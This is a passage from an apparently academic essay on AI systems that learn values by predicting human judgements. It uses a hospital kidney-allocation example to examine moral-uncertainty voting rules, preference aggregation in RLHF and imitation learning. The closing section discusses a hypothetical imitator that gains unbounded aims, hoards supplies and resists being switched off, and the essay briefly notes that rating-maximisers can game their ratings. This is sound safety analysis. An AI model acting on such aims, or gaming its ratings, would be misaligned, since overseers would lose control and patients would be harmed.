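Copying people doesn't avoid the problem. A system can't learn how to respond to these arguments from people who have never considered them. Experts who have considered them disagree, so the designer must decide whom to copy, and Dale and Saad doubt that there are enough suitable examples to train a large model.

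Defenders of learning from human decisions can reply that human judgement is the only source of evidence about values. Philosophers test moral theories against their judgements about cases, and debunking arguments rely on human judgements about what counts as a good reason for a belief. Dale and Saad make a related point about the most ambitious debunking arguments, which conclude that all our values are unreliable. A designer who accepted this conclusion might tell the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, but that instruction is itself a value judgement that the argument would undermine. People also came to see slavery as wrong through human judgement, including the judgement of enslaved people, whom a survey of free citizens would have left out.

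This is a good reply to anyone who hopes for a source of values untouched by human judgement, but it doesn't show that the share of votes is the right summary of the evidence. A historian depends on witnesses, but instead of counting them she asks who was in a position to see, who was repeating someone else's story and who had a reason to lie. A designer can likewise give more weight to agreement between people with different upbringings and interests, and to verdicts that people still hold after learning the facts and hearing the arguments against them.

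The hospital might, for instance, cap its credence at 0.9 however its judges vote on youth and waiting, because they may share a mistake. This would be more sensible than treating a unanimous vote as certainty. But no future vote could show whether 0.9 was the right limit, so the hospital would lose the main advantage of using vote shares, being able to test them against data.

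## Predicting the decision compared with weighing the moral views directly

The hospital could also stop predicting votes. It could list the moral views it takes seriously, give each one a credence, and calculate a decision from them. The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If *c*₁ is the credence in view 1 and *v*₁(X) is the value of treating X according to view 1, then

*EC*(X) = *c*₁*v*₁(X) + *c*₂*v*₂(X) + …

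and the hospital treats the patient with the higher total. This method can disagree with a prediction of what people would decide, even when both start from the same people and the prediction is perfect.

### Two views and three different votes

Suppose the hospital takes only two views seriously. According to view 1, treatment should do as much good as possible. X would gain slightly more from it, so view 1 ranks X above Y by 1 unit. According to view 2, a waiting list is a promise. Passing over Y would break it, so view 2 ranks Y above X by 10 units. The hospital has a credence of 0.7 in view 1 and 0.3 in view 2, so X's advantage in expected choiceworthiness is

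0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

The hospital should therefore treat Y. View 1 is more likely to be right, but going against it would be a small mistake, while going against view 2 could be a serious one. People often reason this way about facts. A doctor who is 70% sure that a drug is safe won't prescribe it for a mild headache if being wrong could kill the patient.

Now suppose the hospital predicts what its 100 judges would decide. The answer depends on how the judges deal with their own uncertainty.

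| How the judges decide | Votes for X |
|---|---|
| 70 accept only view 1, and 30 accept only view 2 | 70 |
| All have credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and follow the likelier view | 100 |
| All have credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and maximise expected choiceworthiness | 0 |

The average credence in each view is the same in all three rows, but the vote for X ranges from none to unanimous. A predicted decision therefore depends on a method of handling uncertainty about values, even if nobody has stated the method. Real judges probably use a mixture of methods, and a system trained on their votes would reproduce the results without revealing the mixture.

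### Measuring two views in the same units

The calculation for the hospital depends heavily on the figure of 10. Y has the higher total only if the gap between the patients under view 2 is more than about 2.3 times the gap under view 1 (0.7/0.3), and neither view determines this ratio. Multiplying all of view 2's scores by 100 would not change how it ranks the options, but would give it 100 times the influence on the total. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that some views may be fundamentally incomparable. Their main example is utilitarianism and deontology, a family of views that judge acts by whether they follow moral rules.

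They also mention the more hopeful possibility that a common scale exists but is hard to find. Designers might then infer it from people's judgements about what should be done when they are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose a judge with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 considers a series of patients like Y who have waited less and less time. If she switches to X when the wait falls below three years, breaking a promise to someone who has waited three years is about 2.3 times as bad as losing X's extra benefit. Recorded decisions would then help set the units for explicit weighing.

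This works only if the judge maximises expected choiceworthiness. If she just follows the view she thinks more likely, she will choose X no matter how long Y has waited, and the designer will wrongly infer that view 2 treats broken promises as trivial. This is another case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because no one can infer the scale from her choices without already knowing how she makes them.

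### When an unlikely view decides everything

Even with a common scale, a view that almost nobody believes can determine the result. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms before its human colleagues arrive. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. The left-hand room, whose door is closed, is equally likely to contain four people or nobody.

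The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian view based on expected lives, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological view on which abandoning someone in plain danger is a terrible wrong, and under which the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though it is 99% confident in the view that favours going left.

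Szabo and colleagues prove that, under expected choiceworthiness, adding views with any total credence, however small, can settle the ranking if their stakes are high enough. For example, a view with a credence of 0.01 outweighs a rival with a credence of 0.99 if its gap in choiceworthiness between the options is more than 99 times as large. In the robot's case, the gap is 9,000 times as large.

One remedy is to drop extreme scores before taking the average. With a 10% trim, the robot ignores views at either extreme whose total credence is at most 0.1. This removes the deontological view, and the robot goes left. Another remedy is to rank options by their median score, which prevents fanaticism completely. But if one view has a credence above 0.5, the median depends on that view alone. The hospital would treat X even if Y scored a million units higher than X under view 2. Szabo and colleagues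 think a moderate trim is probably the best compromise, although it creates an odd threshold. With a 10% trim, an extreme view with a credence of 0.11 would keep its full influence, while one with 0.09 would have none.

I don't think any formula can separate fanaticism from proper concern about stakes, because the hospital's decision to treat Y and the robot's decision to go right come from the same arithmetic. The difference is that a credence of 0.3 seems high enough to deserve attention and a credence of 0.01 doesn't. Predicting votes gives some protection against fanaticism, because one judge in 100 with an extreme view still has only one vote, whatever that judge thinks is at stake. For the same reason, the vote can't show when a minority is right to be alarmed.

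### Letting the views vote

Designers who can't find a common scale can give each view influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of how large its scores are. Ecoffet and Lehman call this "proportional say" and tested two versions of it in reinforcement learning. Both versions use a separate learner for each view.

In Nash voting, each learner learns to vote in the way that leads to the best future according to its moral view. All the learners have the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its view and takes the action with the highest total. Because the learners compete, they learn to vote tactically.

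In variance voting, each learner estimates how good the future would be, by the standards of its view, after each possible action, rather than choosing how to vote. It has to assume that the compromise between the views will determine later actions too, because otherwise its estimates would be too optimistic. To put the views on a similar scale, the program subtracts the average from each view's estimates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the credence in each view and adds them up across views.

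Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless someone intervenes. In one version, the program could push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. They scored the options as follows, where *N* is the number of people on the main track.

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
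|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*N* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is an obvious compromise when *N* is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. Each learner voted for the action it preferred, so the result was whatever the view with the higher credence recommended. Variance voting chose switching when the credences were similar. For example, if *N* is 10 and the credences are equal, treating the dilemma as a single choice gives totals of 0.49 for switching, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing.

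The stakes also had no effect on Nash voting when the program faced only one dilemma. In a simpler version with a single bystander on the side track, the more likely view won no matter how many people were on the main track. When the program faced two dilemmas in a row and didn't know what would be at stake in the second, the learners sometimes saved votes for it, so the stakes made some difference.

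Variance voting measures the stakes under each view relative to what is usually at stake under that view. Suppose the gap between patients is typically 1 unit under view 1 and 2 units under view 2. View 2's gap of 10 is then five times its usual size, so Y wins by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to 0.7. If view 2's typical gap is instead 10, this gap is only its usual size, and X wins by 0.7 to 0.3. A view on which every decision is momentous therefore gains no extra influence, which prevents much of the fanaticism. But if a view is right that every decision in a hospital is momentous, variance voting will not reflect that.

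Adding an option that no moral view recommends can also change the method's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simpler dilemma, with scores of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither view would ever recommend this action, but adding it made the program do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched the trolley. The action greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, and dividing by this larger spread makes the difference between one death and five tiny. If the dilemma is treated as a single choice and there are always five people on the main track, the program switches whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the doomsday action raises this threshold to about 89%.

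A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow suggests that faults like this are hard to avoid. When there are at least three options, a non-random rule for combining rankings cannot always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one voter a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity but can be affected by irrelevant options like doomsday. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, though they haven't proved it, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimity. These experiments are useful for comparing voting rules, but the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the experiments don't show that a program can work out what a moral view implies in an ordinary hospital.

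### The voting rule hidden in pooled comparisons

Training a model on people's choices between pairs of options still commits the designer to a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for a developer who pools comparisons from different people and fits the usual logistic choice model, as in RLHF. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins when people compare it with another.

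Suppose 51 judges rank three treatment policies A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, C, A. In elections, the Borda count usually gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it.

| | Points from 51 judges | Points from 49 judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

Policy A beats B by 51 votes to 49 and beats C by the same margin, but the model ranks B first. Its best-fitting scores imply that a judge will prefer A to B only 33% of the time, when the true figure is 51%. A single score for each policy can't represent two groups that disagree in this way.

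B may well be the better choice, since every judge ranks it first or second, while 49 judges rank A last. But the designer hasn't decided to favour compromise, and without C in the survey, A would win by 51 to 49. The effect resembles that of the doomsday option, except that here the designer may have added C only to get more varied data.

Judges can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's 51 supporters pretend to rank C above B, the totals become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI systems may have the same incentive to misreport.

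The method loses information about stakes too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit each from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units,

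but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against showing it. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average user would lose 0.4, yet the comparisons would still go 80 to 20. No method that uses only these comparisons can tell the two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit, which even unlimited comparisons can't remove. The learned ranking does match average utility in some cases, such as when people's individual scores vary around the average in the same way for every option. In the Pell Grant case, opinions vary much more about one option than the other.

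One proposal is to learn a range of possible scores for each option, so that a system can be cautious where people disagree. Models were trained on data in which some people had judged which chatbot answers were more helpful and others had judged which were less harmful. An ordinary model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to elicit one. One version of the proposed model did worse, at 32.1%, when it used the average of each range. Using a score near the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness was still 66.2%, compared with the ordinary model's 68.2%. For the hospital, a model like this could identify patients over whom the judges are split, but not how bad each side thinks the other's choice would be.

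### Weights that change with the situation

The voting rules described so far give each view the same credence for every option. *Accounting for Context*, by Szabo and Modgil (2025), argues that this is a mistake because some views are harder to apply in some situations. Surveys usually describe simple imaginary cases, but a real robot might have too little time to calculate the consequences that matter to a utilitarian, or might face an emergency the people who wrote its rules never imagined. Szabo and Modgil suggest lowering the credence in a view for any option that can't be assessed reliably with that view in the circumstances.

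Their example again involves a robot and two burning rooms, this time in a hospital. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which assesses each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level view, on which it should follow rules where they exist and calculate consequences elsewhere. On both views, the robot should choose the left room.

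The robot is bad at predicting consequences, so Szabo and Modgil multiply their credence in a moral view by 0.1 wherever that view relies on such a prediction. They reduce both credences for the left room, but only the credence in act utilitarianism for the right room, where the two-level view relies on a rule to save lives. They then rescale the two credences for each room so that they add up to 1.

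| | Left: score | Left: credence | Right: score | Right: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level view | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right, although both views prefer the left. Szabo and Modgil consider this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every part of a data set reverses in the combined data. In the best-known case, as they describe it, departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at higher rates than men, but women more often applied to departments that admitted few people, so the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate.

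I don't think this example is a good reason to overrule two views that agree. The right room benefits because the two-level view, which happens to give both rooms higher scores, has more weight there. Subtracting 3 from both of that view's scores would leave its preference unchanged, but the totals would become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot would go left. The reversal therefore depends on each view's zero point as well as its units. The robot could also deal with poor predictions more simply. If it isn't sure that the insulin will remain scarce, it can lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin would save and leave its credences alone. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences as the example does, or that they should.

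But their point about surveys is sound, and it applies equally to predicted verdicts. Judges who read that X would gain more from treatment assume that the forecast is good. A system that copies their verdict when the forecast is little better than a guess will give too much weight to view 1. Economists have also questioned context-free rules for combining preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, weaken Arrow's conditions so that the result can depend on which options are available and on people's preferences about unavailable options.

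### Adding up people and adding up values

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that a designer who tries to avoid these difficulties by counting people's judgements instead of using moral theory still makes moral choices, only at a different point. They distinguish three operations that can all be called "aggregation": combining several values into a verdict on one option, combining verdicts across possible facts and moral views, and combining the preferences of several people.

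One example is a program that decides whether to remove a social media post containing the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it would respect norms that protect children. The photograph is also a historical document and in the public domain, which are two reasons to keep it. If the program counts the considerations for each option, it keeps the photograph by two to one. If it forbids any option with a serious consideration against it, it may have to forbid both keeping and removing the photograph. The same considerations can therefore lead to different verdicts, depending on the rule for combining them.

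Asking 100 people whether to keep the photograph doesn't remove this step, because each person combines the considerations privately and the designer then adds up the results. Baum and Slavkovik also note that the designer still has to choose whose views count, how to collect them and which voting rule to use. The hospital has already faced all three choices, and its model of the votes reflects how each judge treated youth, waiting and doubt.

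This argument shows that counting people is not morally neutral, but not that it is worse than explicit weighing. Good judges may combine values better than any formula, especially if the formula's list of views omits something they notice. Explicit weighing also needs credences, and a designer who takes them from a survey is again treating shares of opinion as degrees of belief. The advantage of explicit weighing is that others can see the numbers and dispute them. Y's family, for example, could argue that a credence of 0.3 in the promise view is too low.

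### What a predicted verdict leaves out

Suppose the hospital told Y when he joined the list that his place wasn't guaranteed, so that view 2 ranks him above X by only 2 units. The calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the hospital should treat X. If each judge accepts only one view, the vote is 70 to 30 for X both before and after the change. If the judges maximise expected choiceworthiness, the number voting for X rises from 0 to 100. A model trained on their earlier votes will predict this reversal only if its data include similar cases and record what the hospital had told the patients. A model that had learned the judges' reasons could work out the effect of a change it had never seen.

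The vote is also a poor guide to whether the hospital should find out more before acting. Suppose that, in the original case, an ethics committee could establish which view is right. If it decides that view 1 is right, the hospital treats X and gains 1 unit compared with treating Y. If it decides that view 2 is right, the hospital treats Y, as it would have done anyway. The expected value of the committee's answer is therefore 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units, and the hospital should wait for it if the loss from delay is smaller than that. An inquiry that could only move the credence in view 2 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4 would have no value here, because the hospital should treat Y unless that credence falls below 1/11.

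None of these figures can come from the vote alone. If the judges all weigh the two views the same way, they vote 100 to 0 for Y and the case looks settled, even though every judge is unsure and the committee's answer would be valuable.

Jeffrey Russell (2021) points out a problem with explicit weighing in *The Value of Normative Information*: in its usual form, expected choiceworthiness can favour not learning the moral truth, even when the information is free. Asking the committee has a 70% chance of leading the hospital to treat X, which scores −10 under view 2. The usual formula counts this against asking, even though the hospital would treat X only after learning that view 2 is wrong.

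| Plan | Ordinary formula | Russell's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Y now | 0 | 0 |
| Treat X now | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Ask, then follow the view that is right | −1.61 | 0.7 |

The revision uses each view's scores only for the possibility that the view is correct. Russell shows that if learning which view is right is always worthwhile, then every view with some chance of being right must have some influence, even if only to break ties. This counts against judges who follow the more likely view and ignore the other even when the more likely view rates the options equally.

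His own examples concern attitudes to risk, and they have an awkward implication. If risk aversion might be rational, no rule can always recommend both learning moral truths and learning ordinary facts, even when neither requires giving anything up. Suppose Rico can take a prize worth 23 units or a gamble, and he isn't sure whether ordinary expected-utility theory or a certain risk-averse theory is right. If the ordinary theory is right, the gamble pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is right, two coin tosses determine what the gamble pays, and that theory values it at 22, so Rico should take the prize. But once he has seen the first toss, the risk-averse theory values the gamble at 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he should gamble either way. Before the toss, he can foresee that looking would lead him to gamble, so he should refuse to look.

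This result is unlikely to cause the hospital problems often, and it doesn't make a predicted vote any more informative about when to investigate. The hospital could keep predicting votes and still recover some of the information they leave out. It could ask each judge which considerations mattered, how confident they are in each, and how bad it would be to choose wrongly in either direction, then calculate a decision from the answers and compare it with the predicted vote. If the calculation favours Y and most judges would choose X, the judges may have overlooked the promise to Y, or the hospital's list of views may lack something they noticed. The hospital should find out which before it treats either patient.

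## What goes wrong when a system copies human decisions

The hospital might stop consulting judges and let a system copy a good doctor if its votes and calculations agree often enough. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a copycat. A copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano considers this protection unusually simple and robust, but he argues that it fails in practice because most machines can't do exactly what a person does.

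### A robot that copies only the failures

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures of similarity, the robot best copies this person by knocking the blocks over every time.

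| Robot | Chance that one attempt matches the person's | KL divergence from the person | How often an evaluator can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 0.25% | Infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite | 100% |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the robot produces an outcome with probability *r* and the person produces it with probability *h*, the divergence is the sum of *r* × ln(*r*/*h*) over all outcomes. A robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3. Any robot that sometimes stacks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the person never does and *h* is therefore zero for that outcome.

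The evaluator in the last column sees one attempt, knows both sets of probabilities and is equally likely to be watching the person or the robot. A robot that fails 5% of the time is as hard to identify as one that always fails. If the score also depends on the evaluator's confidence, the robot that always fails does best.

Most imitation training reverses the roles in the KL divergence and penalises the robot for giving a low probability to what the person did, but this doesn't help. Suppose the robot can manage a 3-second stack at most once in 1,000 attempts. The person sometimes failed but never stacked slowly, so giving probability to failure raises the robot's score a little, while giving it to slow stacking doesn't raise it at all. The robot therefore gets its best score by failing the other 999 times.

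A doctor may examine most patients by hand and send a few home with advice to return if they feel worse. A program that can't examine anyone can copy only the decision to send patients home with that advice.

One remedy is to have the person operate the robot by remote control. Christiano suggests this to explain what it means for a person to be in the machine's situation, but it would also fix the block-stacking problem. The person would need 10 seconds too, so the robot would have slow but successful attempts to copy. Remote control wouldn't help if the machine's judgement were the weak point. A doctor working through the program's screen might still notice from a patient's wording that something was wrong, and the program might miss it.

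Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise an outcome or a rating. With inverse reinforcement learning, a program could infer that the person wants the blocks stacked, and the robot would then stack them slowly. But the program would have to assume that the collapses were accidents, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it can't learn from behaviour alone. It would also have to guess how much speed matters, because the person never had to choose between a slow stack and a failed one.

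A rater could supply this information by giving the slow stack nine out of ten and the collapse zero. But a system that maximises its ratings may get high ones without doing what the rater wants. Christiano thinks maximisation is a sensible fallback and better understood than the alternatives, but he would still like to repair direct imitation to avoid some of maximisation's problems.

### Copies that outperform the people they copy

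A simple model of someone's decisions can also be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of these scores to each psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test how accurate the psychologists and the formulas were.

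| | Correlation of the ratings with the diagnosis | Correlation of the formula with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The best possible weighted sum, which Goldberg fitted to the diagnoses themselves, had a correlation of 0.46 with them. The formulas copied from the psychologists were generally still more accurate than the psychologists when he built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

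Goldberg explains the advantage with an equation. Let *G* be the correlation between a psychologist's formula and the best formula, *R*ₑ the correlation between the best formula and the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ the correlation between the psychologist's formula and the psychologist's ratings. Then

accuracy of the formula = *G* × *R*ₑ

accuracy of the psychologist = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *N*,

where *N* is whatever the psychologist gains from valid patterns that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was about 0.31. *R*ₛ was 0.77, so ratings that departed from the formula cost the psychologist about 0.07. The extra patterns recovered less than 0.05.

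People depart from their own formulas partly because they get tired, bored or distracted, and the formula removes these random errors. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes many of these errors, which is probably why a formula fitted to the average did no better than the average itself. The hospital already pools 100 judges, so it would probably gain little accuracy by fitting a formula to their combined choices.

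In *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, Dawes (1971) found that a formula representing an admissions committee's judgement predicted students' success better than the committee did. The formula removes the committee's inconsistency, but that may not fully explain the improvement. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) reports that even formulas with random weights outperformed real judges, provided that each weight had the correct sign. If higher grades and higher test scores both predict success, almost any formula that rewards both will be useful. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews evidence that formulas with roughly chosen weights, including those copied from a judge, predict better than clinical intuition. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a weighted sum at all, and little from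 the judge's wisdom.

These studies could check judgements against a diagnosis or a student's later success, but there is no such check for the choice between X and Y. A formula could remove a doctor's wavering over hard kidney cases by always applying her usual preference. This improves her decisions only if that preference is right. If she is usually prejudiced and occasionally fair, the formula will make her decisions worse by removing the fair ones.

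### Mistakes that a copy keeps

Random errors cancel out over many decisions because they don't favour any particular kind of patient, but a bias does favour one kind and so doesn't cancel out. Suppose the surgeon who favours the top file works in a hospital where the clerk always puts new arrivals on top. She will tend to choose whoever has waited least. A formula fitted to her choices will then count waiting against a patient, even if the order of the files isn't in its data. If the clerk had shuffled the files, most of the surgeon's error would have averaged out.

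Bail decisions raise the same problem with higher stakes. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang report in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that black defendants in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to pay bail to be released. The gap alone doesn't show how much of it was due to prejudice, because the defendants' cases may have differed. But a system trained to predict the decisions would reproduce any prejudice in them. Leaving race out of the data might not help if defendants' addresses carried much of the same information.

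A designer can avoid copying human decisions by predicting what the decisions were supposed to achieve. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) did this for bail, where judges are supposed to release or jail defendants based on what the defendants would do if released. In one simulation, decisions based on the program's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

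Such gains are hard to verify because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A magistrate releases the 50 whose relatives came to court, and 5 of them later miss their trial. A program given only the records and the outcomes of those released estimates that 10% of such defendants would miss their trial, and recommends releasing all 100. If 40% of the other 50 would have missed theirs, the true rate for all 100 is 25%. The data don't show the program's error because the magistrate kept the riskier defendants in jail.

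Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose two magistrates get similar cases. The strict one releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 miss their trial. The lenient one releases the same kinds of people plus 20 more, and 12 miss their trial. The additional 20 must account for the other 6 missed trials, a rate of 30%. This comparison gives information about people whom only the strict magistrate would jail, but none about the 20 in every 100 whom both would jail.

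Researchers are still working on this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods for evaluating a system with data that the existing decision-makers produced. The developers of these methods have demonstrated them in a criminal justice setting.

Predicting outcomes also requires someone to decide which outcomes count. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about more than the outcome a program predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequality. Even if the hospital could perfectly forecast how many years X and Y would each gain, it would still have to decide how many years of life Y's longer wait should outweigh.

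### From kidney comparisons to transplants

Freedman and colleagues' kidney study lets us follow people's judgements through to simulated transplants. The researchers used people's choices to calculate priority scores, including 1 for the top profile, 0.24 for the second, 0.07 for an otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and 0.003 for the bottom profile.

To break a tie, the program picks the set of trades with the highest total score. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and two patients have type B blood and type A donors. Only one of the type B patients can trade with the type A patient. The ordinary program's choice depends on details of its software, while the new one picks the patient with the higher score. The researchers didn't let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because nobody had asked the respondents to weigh two patients of one kind against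 three of another.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each program. Patients and donors joined and left the pool, and half of the planned matches fell through. Both programs matched about 61.7% of patients overall. The ordinary one matched about 62% of patients with each profile, whereas the new one matched a larger share of patients with the profiles that people preferred and a smaller share of the rest.

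Most of this effect fell on patients who were already hard to match, either because they had type O blood and could receive only a type O kidney, or because their donor had type AB blood and could give only to type AB patients. The two programs gave similar results for everyone else. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood therefore lost much more from the respondents' judgements than a similar patient whose blood type was easier to match. The respondents couldn't have intended this, because the profiles they compared didn't mention blood type.

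The strength of people's preferences hardly mattered either. The researchers replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, which kept the order of the profiles but made the gaps tiny, and the matches stayed almost the same. A narrow preference can therefore have nearly the same effect as an overwhelming one when a program applies it to every tie. A hospital that wanted narrow preferences to have small effects would need a different rule, such as a lottery weighted by the scores.

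Later interviews suggest that such scores can also misrepresent how people think. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and half used thresholds or otherwise didn't give each extra unit of a feature the same weight. For example, someone might treat all patients under 60 alike and give older ones lower priority. Freedman and colleagues' survey couldn't have detected this, because its patients were all either 30 or 70. A formula that drew a straight line between those ages would favour a 30-year-old over a 50-year-old, even though the person in this example would have no preference between them.

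People also simplified hard choices by ignoring some features or giving patients points for favourable ones, and their methods differed most in cases they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues argue that a good model should keep these considered steps and discard noise, but a weighted sum discards both. Goldberg's psychologists lost little accuracy this way, but in a moral judgement a threshold may be the principle that matters most to the person. The researchers interviewed only 20 people, recruited online, so the results can't establish how common such principles are. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and keep substantial oversight.

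### When the person and the system know different things

Freedman and colleagues warn that people who set priorities for a real exchange should have access to expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Their respondents had no such advice, and some may have ranked these patients lower as a precaution. A system that knew the prognosis would be wrong to copy that precaution for a patient whose cancer was very unlikely to return.

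The cost of copying a cautious decision can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A or drug B. Drug A is worth 10 to most patients but costs 50 if the patient is allergic to it, and 10% of patients are. Drug B is worth 6 to everyone. If the doctor can't test for the allergy, drug A is worth on average

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4,

so she sensibly gives everyone drug B. A system that can see complete allergy records but copies her will also give everyone drug B. If it used the records, it could give drug A to the 90% who aren't allergic, which would raise the average value from 6 to 9.6.

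Copying can also go wrong when the person has information that the system lacks. Suppose the doctor asks every patient about the allergy, but the system is given only her prescriptions, 90% of which are for drug A. If the system always prescribes drug A, the average value is 4. If it chooses at random, prescribing each drug as often as she does, the average is 4.2. It would do better than either by giving everyone drug B, which she rarely prescribes.

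The system needs to learn how she weighs the two risks. With these values, drug A is the better choice if the chance of an allergy is below about 6.7%. The system can apply this threshold, like the juror's, to whatever information it has. If the records contain only a third of all allergies, for example, a patient with none recorded still has a 6.9% chance of being allergic, so the cautious choice, drug B, remains better.

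The hospital could also give some of its doctors the same information the system has and record what they decide. But if the system uses hundreds of measurements that no doctor could absorb, nobody can show what a doctor would do with all of them.

### Whether an imitator could acquire aims of its own

People plan, so a program that predicts their decisions well may have to plan too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation training will probably produce an approximation of how people plan, and that an error in the approximation could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the program learns to plan without that limit.

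Suppose a nurse orders enough supplies to last until the end of her shift. A program that learned how she plans but not when to stop might try to keep the ward supplied forever. It would have a reason to hoard stock and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Krueger is very unsure how serious the problem is. He acknowledges that small errors may be harmless, and that designers might restrict a model so that it can't plan.

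Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this and five other arguments that a strong imitator might cause human extinction. They argue mainly that no person has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few people with such control would let everyone die, so a program that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. Training that rewards accurate imitation strongly discourages such behaviour, so they think anyone who expects it should explain in detail how it would arise.

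Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's worry as a claim about simplicity. "Achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a program might learn the simpler one and pursue the goal by any available means. They answer that the simpler idea doesn't fit people's recorded actions, since even the most thorough people don't try to take over the world to make sure they finish a task. Treating a few actions as optimal and the rest as human would be an awkward explanation of the whole data set, and training would tend to find a slightly different explanation if it fitted the data better.

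This reply is convincing if the faulty planner would have behaved differently from the person during training. A program that planned to stock the ward forever would order more gauze than the nurse on its first day, and training would correct it. The reply is weaker if the difference would appear only in situations the records don't cover. Nobody in the records has had the chance to control everyone else, so the records contain no direct evidence of what people would do with that power. Even so, Cohen and Hutter's view that very few people would accept human extinction seems plausible. But their conclusion is only about extinction, and an imitator could acquire aims that harm a hospital's patients without threatening humanity.

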